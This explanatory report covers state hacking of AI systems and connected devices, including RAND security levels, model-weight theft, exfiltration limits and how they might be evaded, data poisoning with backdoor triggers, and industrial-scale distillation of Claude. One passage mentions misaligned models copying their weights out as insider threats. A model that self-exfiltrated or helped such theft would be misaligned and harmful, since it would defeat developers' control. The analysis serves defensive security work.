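# State hacking of commercial AI systems and connected devices, and its use in geopolitical conflict

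## How a state can exploit another country's AI systems and connected devices

State hacking is computer intrusion by a government, or by a group working for one, to gain something from a rival. Many of its targets belong to private companies. One kind of target is the commercial AI system, an AI model and its surrounding software that a company builds and sells or lets others use, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Another is the connected device, a physical machine that someone can reach over a network, such as a camera, a car or a solar inverter (which converts a solar panel's current into the kind the grid uses). Ministries, armies and power companies often buy these products from the same suppliers as everyone else, so a rival state that finds a way into one product may gain access to every organization that uses it.

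### What the targets consist of

The core of a commercial AI system is a very large set of numbers called the model weights. A company produces them through training, in which its computers process a huge collection of text, pictures or other material, called the training data, and adjust the numbers until the model gives useful answers. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* describes the weights as the values that hold a model's capabilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without asking the company. The company runs its own copy on servers in data centres, and customers reach it through user accounts. Many systems can also use tools to search the web, run programs or send messages.

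A connected device has sensors, such as a lens, microphone or satellite receiver, and controls that act on the world, such as brakes, valves or switches. In factories and waterworks, the controls often belong to an industrial controller, a small computer that runs pumps, valves and breakers. A network link connects the device to its owner and often to its manufacturer, whose update server can send it new software without anyone touching it (an over-the-air update). Supplier access, the standing connection a manufacturer keeps for updates and diagnosis, gives the manufacturer, or anyone who controls the company, some power over machines it sold years ago.

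### Copy, misuse, tamper, watch, disable

An attacker can copy an AI system by stealing its weights. For example, an intelligence service could pay an engineer at the company to steal them. Within a month, the service could be running the model on its own computers, and the company could not switch it off. Distillation is slower but doesn't require a break-in. The attacker asks the model a large number of questions through ordinary accounts, then trains a second model on the answers, which gives it some of the first model's abilities.

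In misuse, an attacker uses a system's normal service for their own ends without altering the system. An officer might open an account under a false name and have the model sort ten thousand stolen letters by whether the writer seems to be in debt.

Tampering changes what a system does while its owner continues to trust it. For example, a state could add mislabelled photographs to public image collections. If a company trained an image model on them, the model might later identify a certain missile launcher as a logging truck. This is data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change what a model learns. Both models and devices can also have backdoors. This model would have one if it gave the false answer only when a chosen trigger was present, such as a painted mark on the launcher's roof.

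To spy through a connected device, a state needs access only to its sensors. A navy, for example, could use a seafront café's webcam to count the ships that leave harbour each night. Disabling devices requires access to their controls or to the server that sends their updates. A government might force a van maker in its own country to send out an update that immobilises a neighbour's delivery fleet on the morning the neighbour calls up its reservists.

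Computer scientists classify these attacks differently. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, starts with whether the attacker wants to violate availability, integrity or privacy, and adds misuse for generative AI. Disabling a system violates availability and tampering with it violates integrity, while copying and watching both fall mostly under privacy. It is still useful to separate copying from watching when assessing military value, because a state can use a copied model anywhere, whereas watching through a camera gives it knowledge of only one place.

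### From a weakness to a military effect

For a weakness in a product to help an army, someone has to gain access through it, keep that access until it is needed, and then produce an effect that matters at that moment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, uses a similar sequence in its Cyber Threat Framework (ODNI, 2017). In that framework, an intruder establishes persistent access and then extracts data, alters or destroys a system, denies others the use of it, or prepares further operations.

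*PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory published in February 2024, describes in detail how the hacking group Volt Typhoon gained and kept access to networks. CISA, the US agency for the security of civilian networks, wrote it with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partners abroad. The agencies say the Chinese state sponsors the group. Volt Typhoon usually got in through flaws in equipment at the edge of a network, such as routers and firewalls. It then stole administrators' passwords, logged in as if it were staff and used tools already on the machines, which left little for security software to detect.

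The intruders kept returning to the same organisations over years to check and renew their access. They probably took the password databases of three central servers from one victim over four years. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside office hours, when a login would look odd. The agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years.

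Many footholds are short-lived. A company installs a security patch, replaces a router or makes everyone choose a new password, perhaps without ever learning that it has shut out a spy. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper on AI and cyber warfare, calls this environmental fragility: small changes that the attacker does not see can cut off access to the target. An attacker who is discovered can lose access even faster, since the victim can then delete the intruder's software and fix the vulnerability. An account on someone else's AI system is among the easiest footholds to lose, because the company can close it. Stolen model weights are the exception because no patch can reach a copy on the thief's own computers, although the copy loses value as companies train better models.

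In battle, an attack also has to take effect on time. Bahrami and colleagues point out that espionage allows more flexibility. Whoever sent Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, did not need a particular centrifuge to fail on a particular day. The hackers who took personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management needed to succeed only once. An air force that wants to disable a radar at three in the morning needs the attack to work at that time, with the result its planners predicted, and probably again the following night.

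*The Subversive Trilemma*, a 2021 paper by Lennart Maschmeyer, explains why improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to reduce the others. Speed depends on the time from the operation's start to its effect. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's control over both the system and the consequences. Hackers in a hurry study the target less and overlook things. Hackers who spread their access widely give more victims a chance to notice them, and hackers who take every care may need years.

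Maschmeyer tested the idea on five operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2017 that were attributed to Russian-sponsored hackers. In the first, hackers got into the election commission's computers after Ukraine announced an unexpected presidential election, and within two or three months they had malware ready to cripple the machines. They released it four days before the vote, but the commission restored its systems from backups the hackers had overlooked, and the election went ahead. Two later operations against the power grid took 19 and 31 months to prepare, but engineers reversed the first in six hours and the second in 75 minutes. Maschmeyer judged that only NotPetya, malware that destroyed data on a very large scale in 2017, had a measurable effect on the balance of power. It also caused collateral damage that its makers had not intended.

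Five operations by one state against one neighbour are limited evidence for a general law, and all predate current AI. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that Maschmeyer's conclusion that cyber operations have limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that although states can use cyber operations in many settings, the operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, they should be least effective in war.

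Bahrami and colleagues accept that the trade-off held in the past, but attribute it to the limits of human operators. They expect AI to loosen it because software could watch a target continuously, repair broken access and keep several routes open at once. Their most striking case is Iran's petrol stations. Hackers whom they identify as Israeli disabled about 80 per cent of the stations in October 2021 and about 70 per cent in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to strengthen its defences. Hackers therefore disrupted the same target twice, either by keeping their old access or by finding a new way in. AI's role is much less clear. Bahrami and colleagues argue for it largely on the grounds that people could hardly have monitored so much access unaided, and they concede that open sources contain no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign. They also grant that defenders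 can use the same technology to find and patch flaws. The two lead authors work for Dreadnode, whose engineers build offensive cyber agents, and for Cisco, which sells security products, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

### Espionage, pre-positioning and attack

Espionage means secretly taking information. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access in peacetime for use in a later crisis or war. An attack, in the narrow sense, begins when the intruder changes, stops or destroys something.

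Governments tolerate a good deal of espionage. When newspapers reported in December 2026 that hackers linked to China had probably entered CIA and FBI systems, President Trump answered, "We spy on China, they spy on us" (Gulf News, *US agency breaches raise alarm*). American officials speak differently about pre-positioning, in which hackers gain access to systems so that they can disrupt them later. When the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) announced the Volt Typhoon advisory, it described a strategic shift in Chinese activity from a focus on espionage to preparation for possible disruptive attacks on critical infrastructure.

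CISA and its partners concluded with high confidence, based on the group's behaviour, that it was preparing to disrupt critical services, though they reported no disruption that it had caused. Its victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the American mainland and in territories including Guam. Once it had passwords, it stayed quiet and did not take the documents a spy would want, but it tested logins to the equipment that runs physical processes. At one organisation it had reached a control system and was in a position to move to a second, and at some sites it could have reached the surveillance cameras. Officials have since used stronger wording. The Washington Times (2026) found a US government web page, CI Fortify, stating that Chinese hackers had successfully planted malware and access points across critical infrastructure. The page linked to what appears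 to be the 2024 advisory, in which the agencies had noted that the group rarely used malware once it was inside.

The same access can be used for spying, held in reserve, or used for sabotage. An intruder with an administrator's password at a port can read the cargo lists, wait, or stop the cranes, and the owner can't tell which is intended until the intruder acts. A hacked street camera can be used for spying and later for aiming missiles. The intruder's own government may not have decided what it wants the access for. *Thought for the week*, an opinion piece by Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on data security, suggests that large states could quietly activate footholds as tension rises, well before any war. The piece gives no example of this, but nothing technical would prevent it, so a government that finds an intruder in its waterworks has to guess what the intruder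 will do.

### Attribution and the evidence behind it

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a survey of attacks between 2012 and 2024, government investigators begin with the intruder's methods and malware, look for the computers that directed the operation, and combine their findings with analysis of who would have had reason to target the victim.

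Each of these clues can mislead. Attackers share tools, such as Artex, the AI-driven hacking program in the December 2026 reports. A Chinese engineer had released it the previous summer to help organisations defend themselves, according to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*. By early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet, so finding Artex on a network doesn't identify the attacker. Attackers also route traffic through other people's machines, as Volt Typhoon did with outdated routers in homes and small offices. The choice of target can mislead too, because more than one government would like to read the FBI's files.

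The Artex case shows that a prominent accusation can rest on little public evidence. Unnamed US officials told *The New York Times* that they suspected hackers tied to China. An FBI alert of 13 November had described the tool without connecting it to the breaches or to any state. Microsoft had reported that a China-aligned group was using Artex against hundreds of organisations, but Gulf News noted that this does not establish that the same group entered the government systems. The Chinese embassy denied the charge. The public record makes Chinese responsibility plausible but does not settle it.

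Establishing whether a state ordered such activity is even harder. When CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, they judged that this had happened "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government," as paraphrased in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The government could have known about the distillation without ordering it.

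Technical reports on hacking are strongest when investigators publish the malware, the addresses and the sequence of events, so that outsiders can repeat the analysis. Companies reporting misuse of their own products often publish less. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state group had used its Claude Code model against about 30 organisations, and claimed high confidence in the attribution. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that no independent agency had confirmed it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, praised the company's openness but asked how it had identified the attacker. Anthropic holds the account records that might answer his question.

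Agencies base their advisories on secret intelligence and on work inside victims' networks, and they choose words such as "may" and "likely" carefully. In American usage, "high confidence" describes the quality of the sources behind a judgement, and the judgement can still be wrong. An advisory signed by many agencies may still rest mainly on evidence from one country. Agencies from five countries signed the Volt Typhoon advisory, but its central assessment came from what the American agencies had seen, and the Canadians rated the direct threat to their own infrastructure as probably lower.

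Claims from unnamed sources are weaker, even when the sources are well placed. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of the five security levels used by RAND, an American research institute. Each level reflects how capable an attacker a developer's protection of its model weights should stop. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributed the rating to "two people familiar with the matter" and added that Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic responded that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

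Laboratory tests are usually the easiest evidence to check, but also the easiest to read too much into. In 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for autonomous security software. According to Bahrami and colleagues, the entrants found 86 per cent of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code. This measures skill at finding flaws, but an attacker with the same skill would still have to use a flaw to enter a working network, stay there unnoticed, and have access ready when a commander asked for it.

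## Theft of model weights from OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers cannot patch a stolen copy of a model's weights, so a thief has to succeed only once. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are obvious targets because their models are among the most capable in the world. Much of the public discussion of such thefts relies on a framework that RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

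### How RAND classifies attacks and attackers

RAND describes 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories. Fifteen of the methods, in four categories, are ordinary computer intrusion. Attackers can exploit a software flaw to run their own code on the company's machines. They can trick an employee into revealing a password, or break the system that checks passwords. They can also look for a way around that system, such as a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine.

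Five methods are specific to AI, including prompts that make a model run an attacker's code, flaws in the software that companies use to build models, and distillation. Three more give access to data or networks that seem out of reach, for instance by picking up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. Seven involve physical entry, from planting a small device in an office to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Three go through a supplier, and five go through the company's own people, by bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting an agent hired.

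RAND searched for evidence that attackers had used each method against real digital systems. If it found no public evidence, it kept the method only if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of those who commented thought the method was new but likely. Attackers have therefore used most of the listed methods, though against all kinds of organisations, not just AI companies.

RAND then sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the money, skill, staff and existing access behind them. One country can run operations in several classes. An intelligence service might run a hundred OC4 operations a year but commit the full resources of OC5 only to a handful that its government treats as a top priority. The protection an AI company needs therefore depends partly on how badly a rival government wants its models.

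The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on the chance that a single operation using it would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. In a press release, RAND (2024) gave the example that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance. The experts rated eight methods as probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may not prepare for them.

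### What each security level demands

Each of RAND's five security levels corresponds to one of its five classes of attacker, so a system at SL3 should stop an OC3 operation. RAND generally placed each protective measure at the lowest level where the attack it counters becomes feasible. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Main additions |
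|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access limits and logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; guarded data centres; logs of all sensitive activity; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Dedicated machines for weights; software that makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive actions; a programme against insider threats; two independent layers of defence |
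| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; a ban on devices near the machines; integrity tests for staff; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top secret intelligence; supervision of everyone with access; very few trusted suppliers; eight layers |

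A company can reach SL1 largely by buying good products and switching on their security settings. SL2 requires ordinary good security practice throughout the company, but still relies on employees being honest. RAND counts insiders among the biggest remaining risks at that level.

At SL3, RAND no longer assumes that employees are honest. Researchers use the weights constantly, but few of their tasks require reading the whole file. RAND therefore recommends that they work through software that lets them run or adjust a model without copying its weights, and that fewer people have access to the weights. These measures also hinder a foreign spy who has taken over an employee's laptop, because the company's systems treat the spy as the employee.

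At SL4 the company builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One example is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The experts overwhelmingly favoured it, although RAND noted in 2024 that it was not yet ready for production use. RAND also judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, which would probably require help from national security agencies.

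The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. They largely accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also warned that its scores might understate the threat, because governments keep their successful operations secret and most advanced intruders go unnoticed for years. It offered the levels as guidance for security teams, not as a certificate. A company's level is therefore an expert judgement about a long list of measures, and competent reviewers could disagree about it.

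### From SL3 to SL5

A company at SL3 can keep its weights on machines that connect to the outside world, provided that it restricts and monitors the connections. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, sets out what the top level would require. The task force is a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. This first draft covers measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, in ten families that follow NIST's catalogue of security controls. The aim is for AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

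They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using state infrastructure and access that its government has built up over decades.

Thiergart and colleagues' design against such an attacker keeps all work on the protected models inside an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Within it, smaller zones called weight enclaves hold the weights and the machines that train, run or study the models. Each enclave occupies a single site and may run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers elsewhere on the isolated network can query a model but cannot read its weights.

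The buildings follow American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. They have shielding against stray radio signals and almost no windows, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. Staff enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, so no one can follow a colleague in. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

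Protecting the weights also requires changes to AI chips. An AI chip normally sits in a larger computer, the host, and an intruder who controls the host may be able to read the chip's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that block the host from reading their memory, decrypt the weights only internally and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips did not fully meet these requirements, because their memory protection depended on the host's processor, and commercial security guarantees generally exclude physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so companies that want them by 2028 have to persuade chipmakers well in advance.

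Several parts of the plan may not work. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor them. They are also unsure whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against a state. No method reliably detects training data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker. The draft currently lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that would provide.

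The design also gives customers no access to any part of the isolated network, because Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that uses a powerful model internally to automate its own AI research. RAND made an exception to full isolation for models in production use, and called for more research into serving customers at SL5. A company might therefore protect an unreleased model at SL5 while the model it sells remains easier to steal.

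### How a limit on outgoing data works

Model weights are much larger than a password or a secret memo, so defenders can slow their theft by limiting how quickly data can leave the enclave that holds them. If hardware enforces this limit, a thief may need years to get the weights out, even if nobody notices the theft.

A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, would fill one terabyte if each parameter took up one byte. A thief could copy it in about 22 hours over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, the same copy would take about 1,000 days, and the company will probably have replaced the model by then.

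A thief could cut the time needed to copy the weights out to 500 days by rounding each number to half a byte, though this would lower the model's quality somewhat. Using ten exits, each with its own limit of one gigabyte a day, would cut it to 100 days. An employee who carries out a disk avoids the limit altogether, so the SL5 design also needs guards and searches.

The limit also applies to legitimate traffic. One gigabyte holds roughly 170 million English words, more than enough for a research group. But if a public service had to share that daily allowance among 170,000 customers, each could receive only 1,000 words a day, with nothing left for pictures. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data, such as removing a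 model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. They acknowledge that limiting output only works while models are much larger than the outputs people need.

### The assessments of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the report cited two unnamed people. If so, the companies should be able to stop most criminals, but a standard operation by a leading state group could succeed. The rating describes how well they could resist a theft and is not evidence that one has taken place.

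Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security, made a similar judgement under her own name. Gupta quotes her as saying they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), told the newspaper that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

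Besides objecting that RAND had no access to its systems, Anthropic said it limits what it publishes about its security controls to avoid helping attackers, according to The Straits Times. RAND did not reply to Reuters. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rating was too low, because an outsider could overlook a weakness as easily as a strong protection that the company keeps secret.

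In its August 2026 risk report, as Gupta summarises it, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. It said it was investing in stronger protections and did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. This is better evidence than a rating from unnamed sources, because a company has little reason to understate its own security. The admission about insiders also fits the claim that Anthropic falls short of SL3, since RAND expects a company at that level to withstand disgruntled employees. However, an insider working for a foreign intelligence service could have far more help than RAND assumes for SL3.

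Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the ways to block harmful actions by the company's own models if they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues regard a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, and they expect many of the same defences to work against it.

OpenAI's public answer was much more general. According to Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic*, a Greek account of the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI said that protecting its models was a key priority and that it used several layers of defence, some of which used AI. The company did not contradict the rating or give outsiders a way to check the rating.

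Earlier in 2026, contractors gained access to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, but did not take its weights, so they still depended on computers that Anthropic could shut them out of. The incident is weak evidence about whether a state could copy the weights, because querying a model is much easier than removing a file that the company guards separately. It does show that the people around an AI company matter to its security. RAND's list of attack methods includes both suppliers with access to information and people the company itself has let in.

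### What stronger security costs in speed

Rosen said that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. According to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language account of the same report, she added that these measures would slow the fine-tuning and improvement of models and have a real economic cost.

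The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive programming inside a weight enclave and requires the company to test and sign every change first. A programmer who suspects an error in a training run therefore cannot follow the usual practice of opening the program, changing a line and trying again. If the experiment fails because of a typing mistake, the corrected version has to go through the same procedure.

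Training across several sites would suffer even more. The sites have to exchange large updates to keep working on the same model, but enclaves may have no direct network link to one another, and anything above the data limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that one kind of training could exchange updates by disk once a day, but they accept that the rule may make training across several sites infeasible.

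They try to reduce the burden by keeping most research outside the enclaves. Experiments that a model designs can run on confined machines elsewhere in the isolated network, where code does not need full human review. How much time a company would still lose is uncertain. RAND's experts gave very different estimates of what the stricter measures would cost, and they disagreed about how many people should be able to reach the weights. Some thought the weights could be safe only if access were cut to a few dozen people at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

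Some of the delay has a different cause. In May 2024 RAND listed measures that it thought companies could introduce within a year, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and hiring outsiders to test defences, but it found none of them in wide use. Many of these measures form the core of SL3, so if Rosen is right, both companies have taken more than two years over work that RAND expected to take one. A company that slows down for security also risks falling behind competitors that do not. This supports Neuberger's case for a legal requirement, which would impose the same delay on every American developer, though not on Chinese ones.

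### Whether stolen weights would shift military power

The most immediate benefit to a thief is freedom from the company's control. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse certain requests and can close the accounts of customers who misuse them. A state with its own copy could retrain the model to stop refusing, then use it to plan intrusions or sort intercepted messages without the company seeing the requests. RAND considers unrestricted misuse easy once an attacker has the weights and enough computing power. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

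Theft also saves money. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Politis puts the cost of developing comparable models today in the billions. For a large state, the time saved probably matters more than the money, because a government can find billions more easily than it can make up a year's delay.

The number of AI chips a state has limits how many copies of a stolen model it can run, but a single copy does not need many. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, ten could hold the one-terabyte model from the earlier example, and a few more would provide working space. Almost any state could obtain that many. Giving every staff officer in an army an AI assistant would take thousands of copies and tens of thousands of chips, and a state short of chips would have to take them from its own AI companies.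 A stolen model is therefore most useful for work that a small team can do with a few copies, such as searching for flaws in an enemy's software.

A stolen model also loses value as the other models available to the thief catch up with it. If a state's own companies are six months behind, stealing the leading model gains it about six months, minus the time it takes to get the copy running. If models that anyone can download trail the leaders by only a few months, the gain is just as short even for a state with no AI industry. An army might well spend that long testing the model and training people to use it, so stealing a model that is already on sale would seldom change a military balance by itself.

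An unreleased model can do things that neither the thief nor the thief's enemies have prepared for. The clearest example is the code-breaking discoveries that emerged in late 2026. On 2 December the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. According to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, the agency warned of a "significant threat" from these discoveries together with quantum computers, which could break some present-day codes. It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. A state that had recorded a rival navy's encrypted messages for ten years could suddenly learn how that navy plans and where its submarines have patrolled.

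In a more restrained joint statement the same day, the agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, and they named neither the companies nor the affected codes. Gupta went further than either official statement, writing that US officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had built software capable of breaking some encryption standards. Two days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published a theoretical method that it said nobody could yet use in a practical attack. An American official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The public evidence shows that the NSA took the findings seriously enough to press for faster upgrades, but not that anyone can already read protected military messages.

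Others may make the same discovery, whatever it is. The agencies expect such abilities to spread to criminals and America's adversaries, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Stealing model weights would give a state the ability earlier, perhaps before its rivals had strengthened their encryption. Stronger encryption would then protect new messages, but not those the state had already recorded.

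A thief who wants one discovery may not need the weights. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that hackers could steal code-breaking methods directly from AI companies. Such a method might fit in a one-megabyte document, which would take about a minute and a half to transfer under the one-gigabyte-a-day limit. Someone who stole the model instead would have to get it to rediscover the method without knowing which questions had led to it.

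The same is true of the research insights behind a model, such as a better way to train it. RAND left these out of its 2024 framework partly because they are harder to protect. An architecture is a small enough amount of information for an engineer to memorize, and many more employees need to know it than need to read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues do include research and software in what SL5 should protect, although their data limits offer little help here. For a state with plenty of computers, a better training method could be worth more than a finished model, since it would improve every model the state built afterward.

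The argument that theft would shift military power is strongest for a model that can do AI research. A thief with enough computers could use the copy to develop its successor, and the advantage gained from the theft might grow instead of shrinking. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard chiefly for a company approaching that point, and the scenario *AI 2027* includes a theft of this kind. This outcome remains a projection, and it depends on the thief having far more computers than it takes to run a stolen model. Building a successor requires many experiments and then a full training run, so a state short of chips would find it hard to keep up with the company it stole from.

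## Copying American models through their paid interfaces

Distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission on an industrial scale.

### How one model learns from another

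Developers use "teacher" for the model that supplies the answers and "student" for the model being trained on them. The developer collects the kind of questions the student should learn to handle, such as programming tasks, sends them to the teacher and stores the answers. Training then adjusts the student's weights until the student would probably give the same answers.

A model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let x be the question, y₁ to y_T the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p_θ the probabilities that the student assigns when its weights are θ. The simplest training objective is to make this number as small as possible:

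$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the answer has three tokens, and the student at first gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. It would produce the whole answer one time in ten, and L is 2.3. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the student would produce the answer about 65 times in 100, and L falls to 0.43. Training on millions of answers also changes how the student handles questions nobody asked the teacher, because similar problems require similar steps.

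The formula also explains why distillers want the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusions. A reply of "yes" gives the student only one token to learn from, while a reply that includes the chain of thought, the steps that lead to the answer, may give it several hundred.

The student learns only from the teacher's answers, including any mistakes in them, and may lack abilities that the questions never called for. It also needs considerable ability from the start, which comes from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Distillation can preserve selected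 skills in a model that costs less to run.

A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A student can then try many answers and be trained to favour those that score well, so it may find solutions that Claude would not have written. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese can "never get ahead" because they distil American models (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). That is roughly true of a student that only imitates one teacher, but much less certain for a company that combines several teachers, training on graded answers and its own research.

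### The September advisory and Anthropic's figures

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They made the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

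Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so buyers there need a way around the restriction. The agencies describe requests sent through the American companies' own programming interfaces, through cloud providers, and through aggregators, which offer many models in one place and hide details about the user. Chinese companies also use grey-market middlemen called "transfer stations", and they buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

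In February, Anthropic had already reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model had started the public argument a year earlier, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent of the total.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after the advisory, reports much larger numbers. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

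| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July (92 days) | more than 151 million | 1.64 million |
| Moonshot | May to July (92 days) | more than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | more than 12.1 million | 864,000 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | more than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | more than 400,000 | 20,000 |

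Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That was only about 1.8 times the average, which suggests fairly steady activity over three months. At the peak, each account made roughly 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. The accounts in the February report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each in total.

These figures measure traffic, not how much the copying models learned. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a campaign transfers. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its own AI research. Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in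 ten days. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training, but the practice also deceived customers, who paid for one model and got another.

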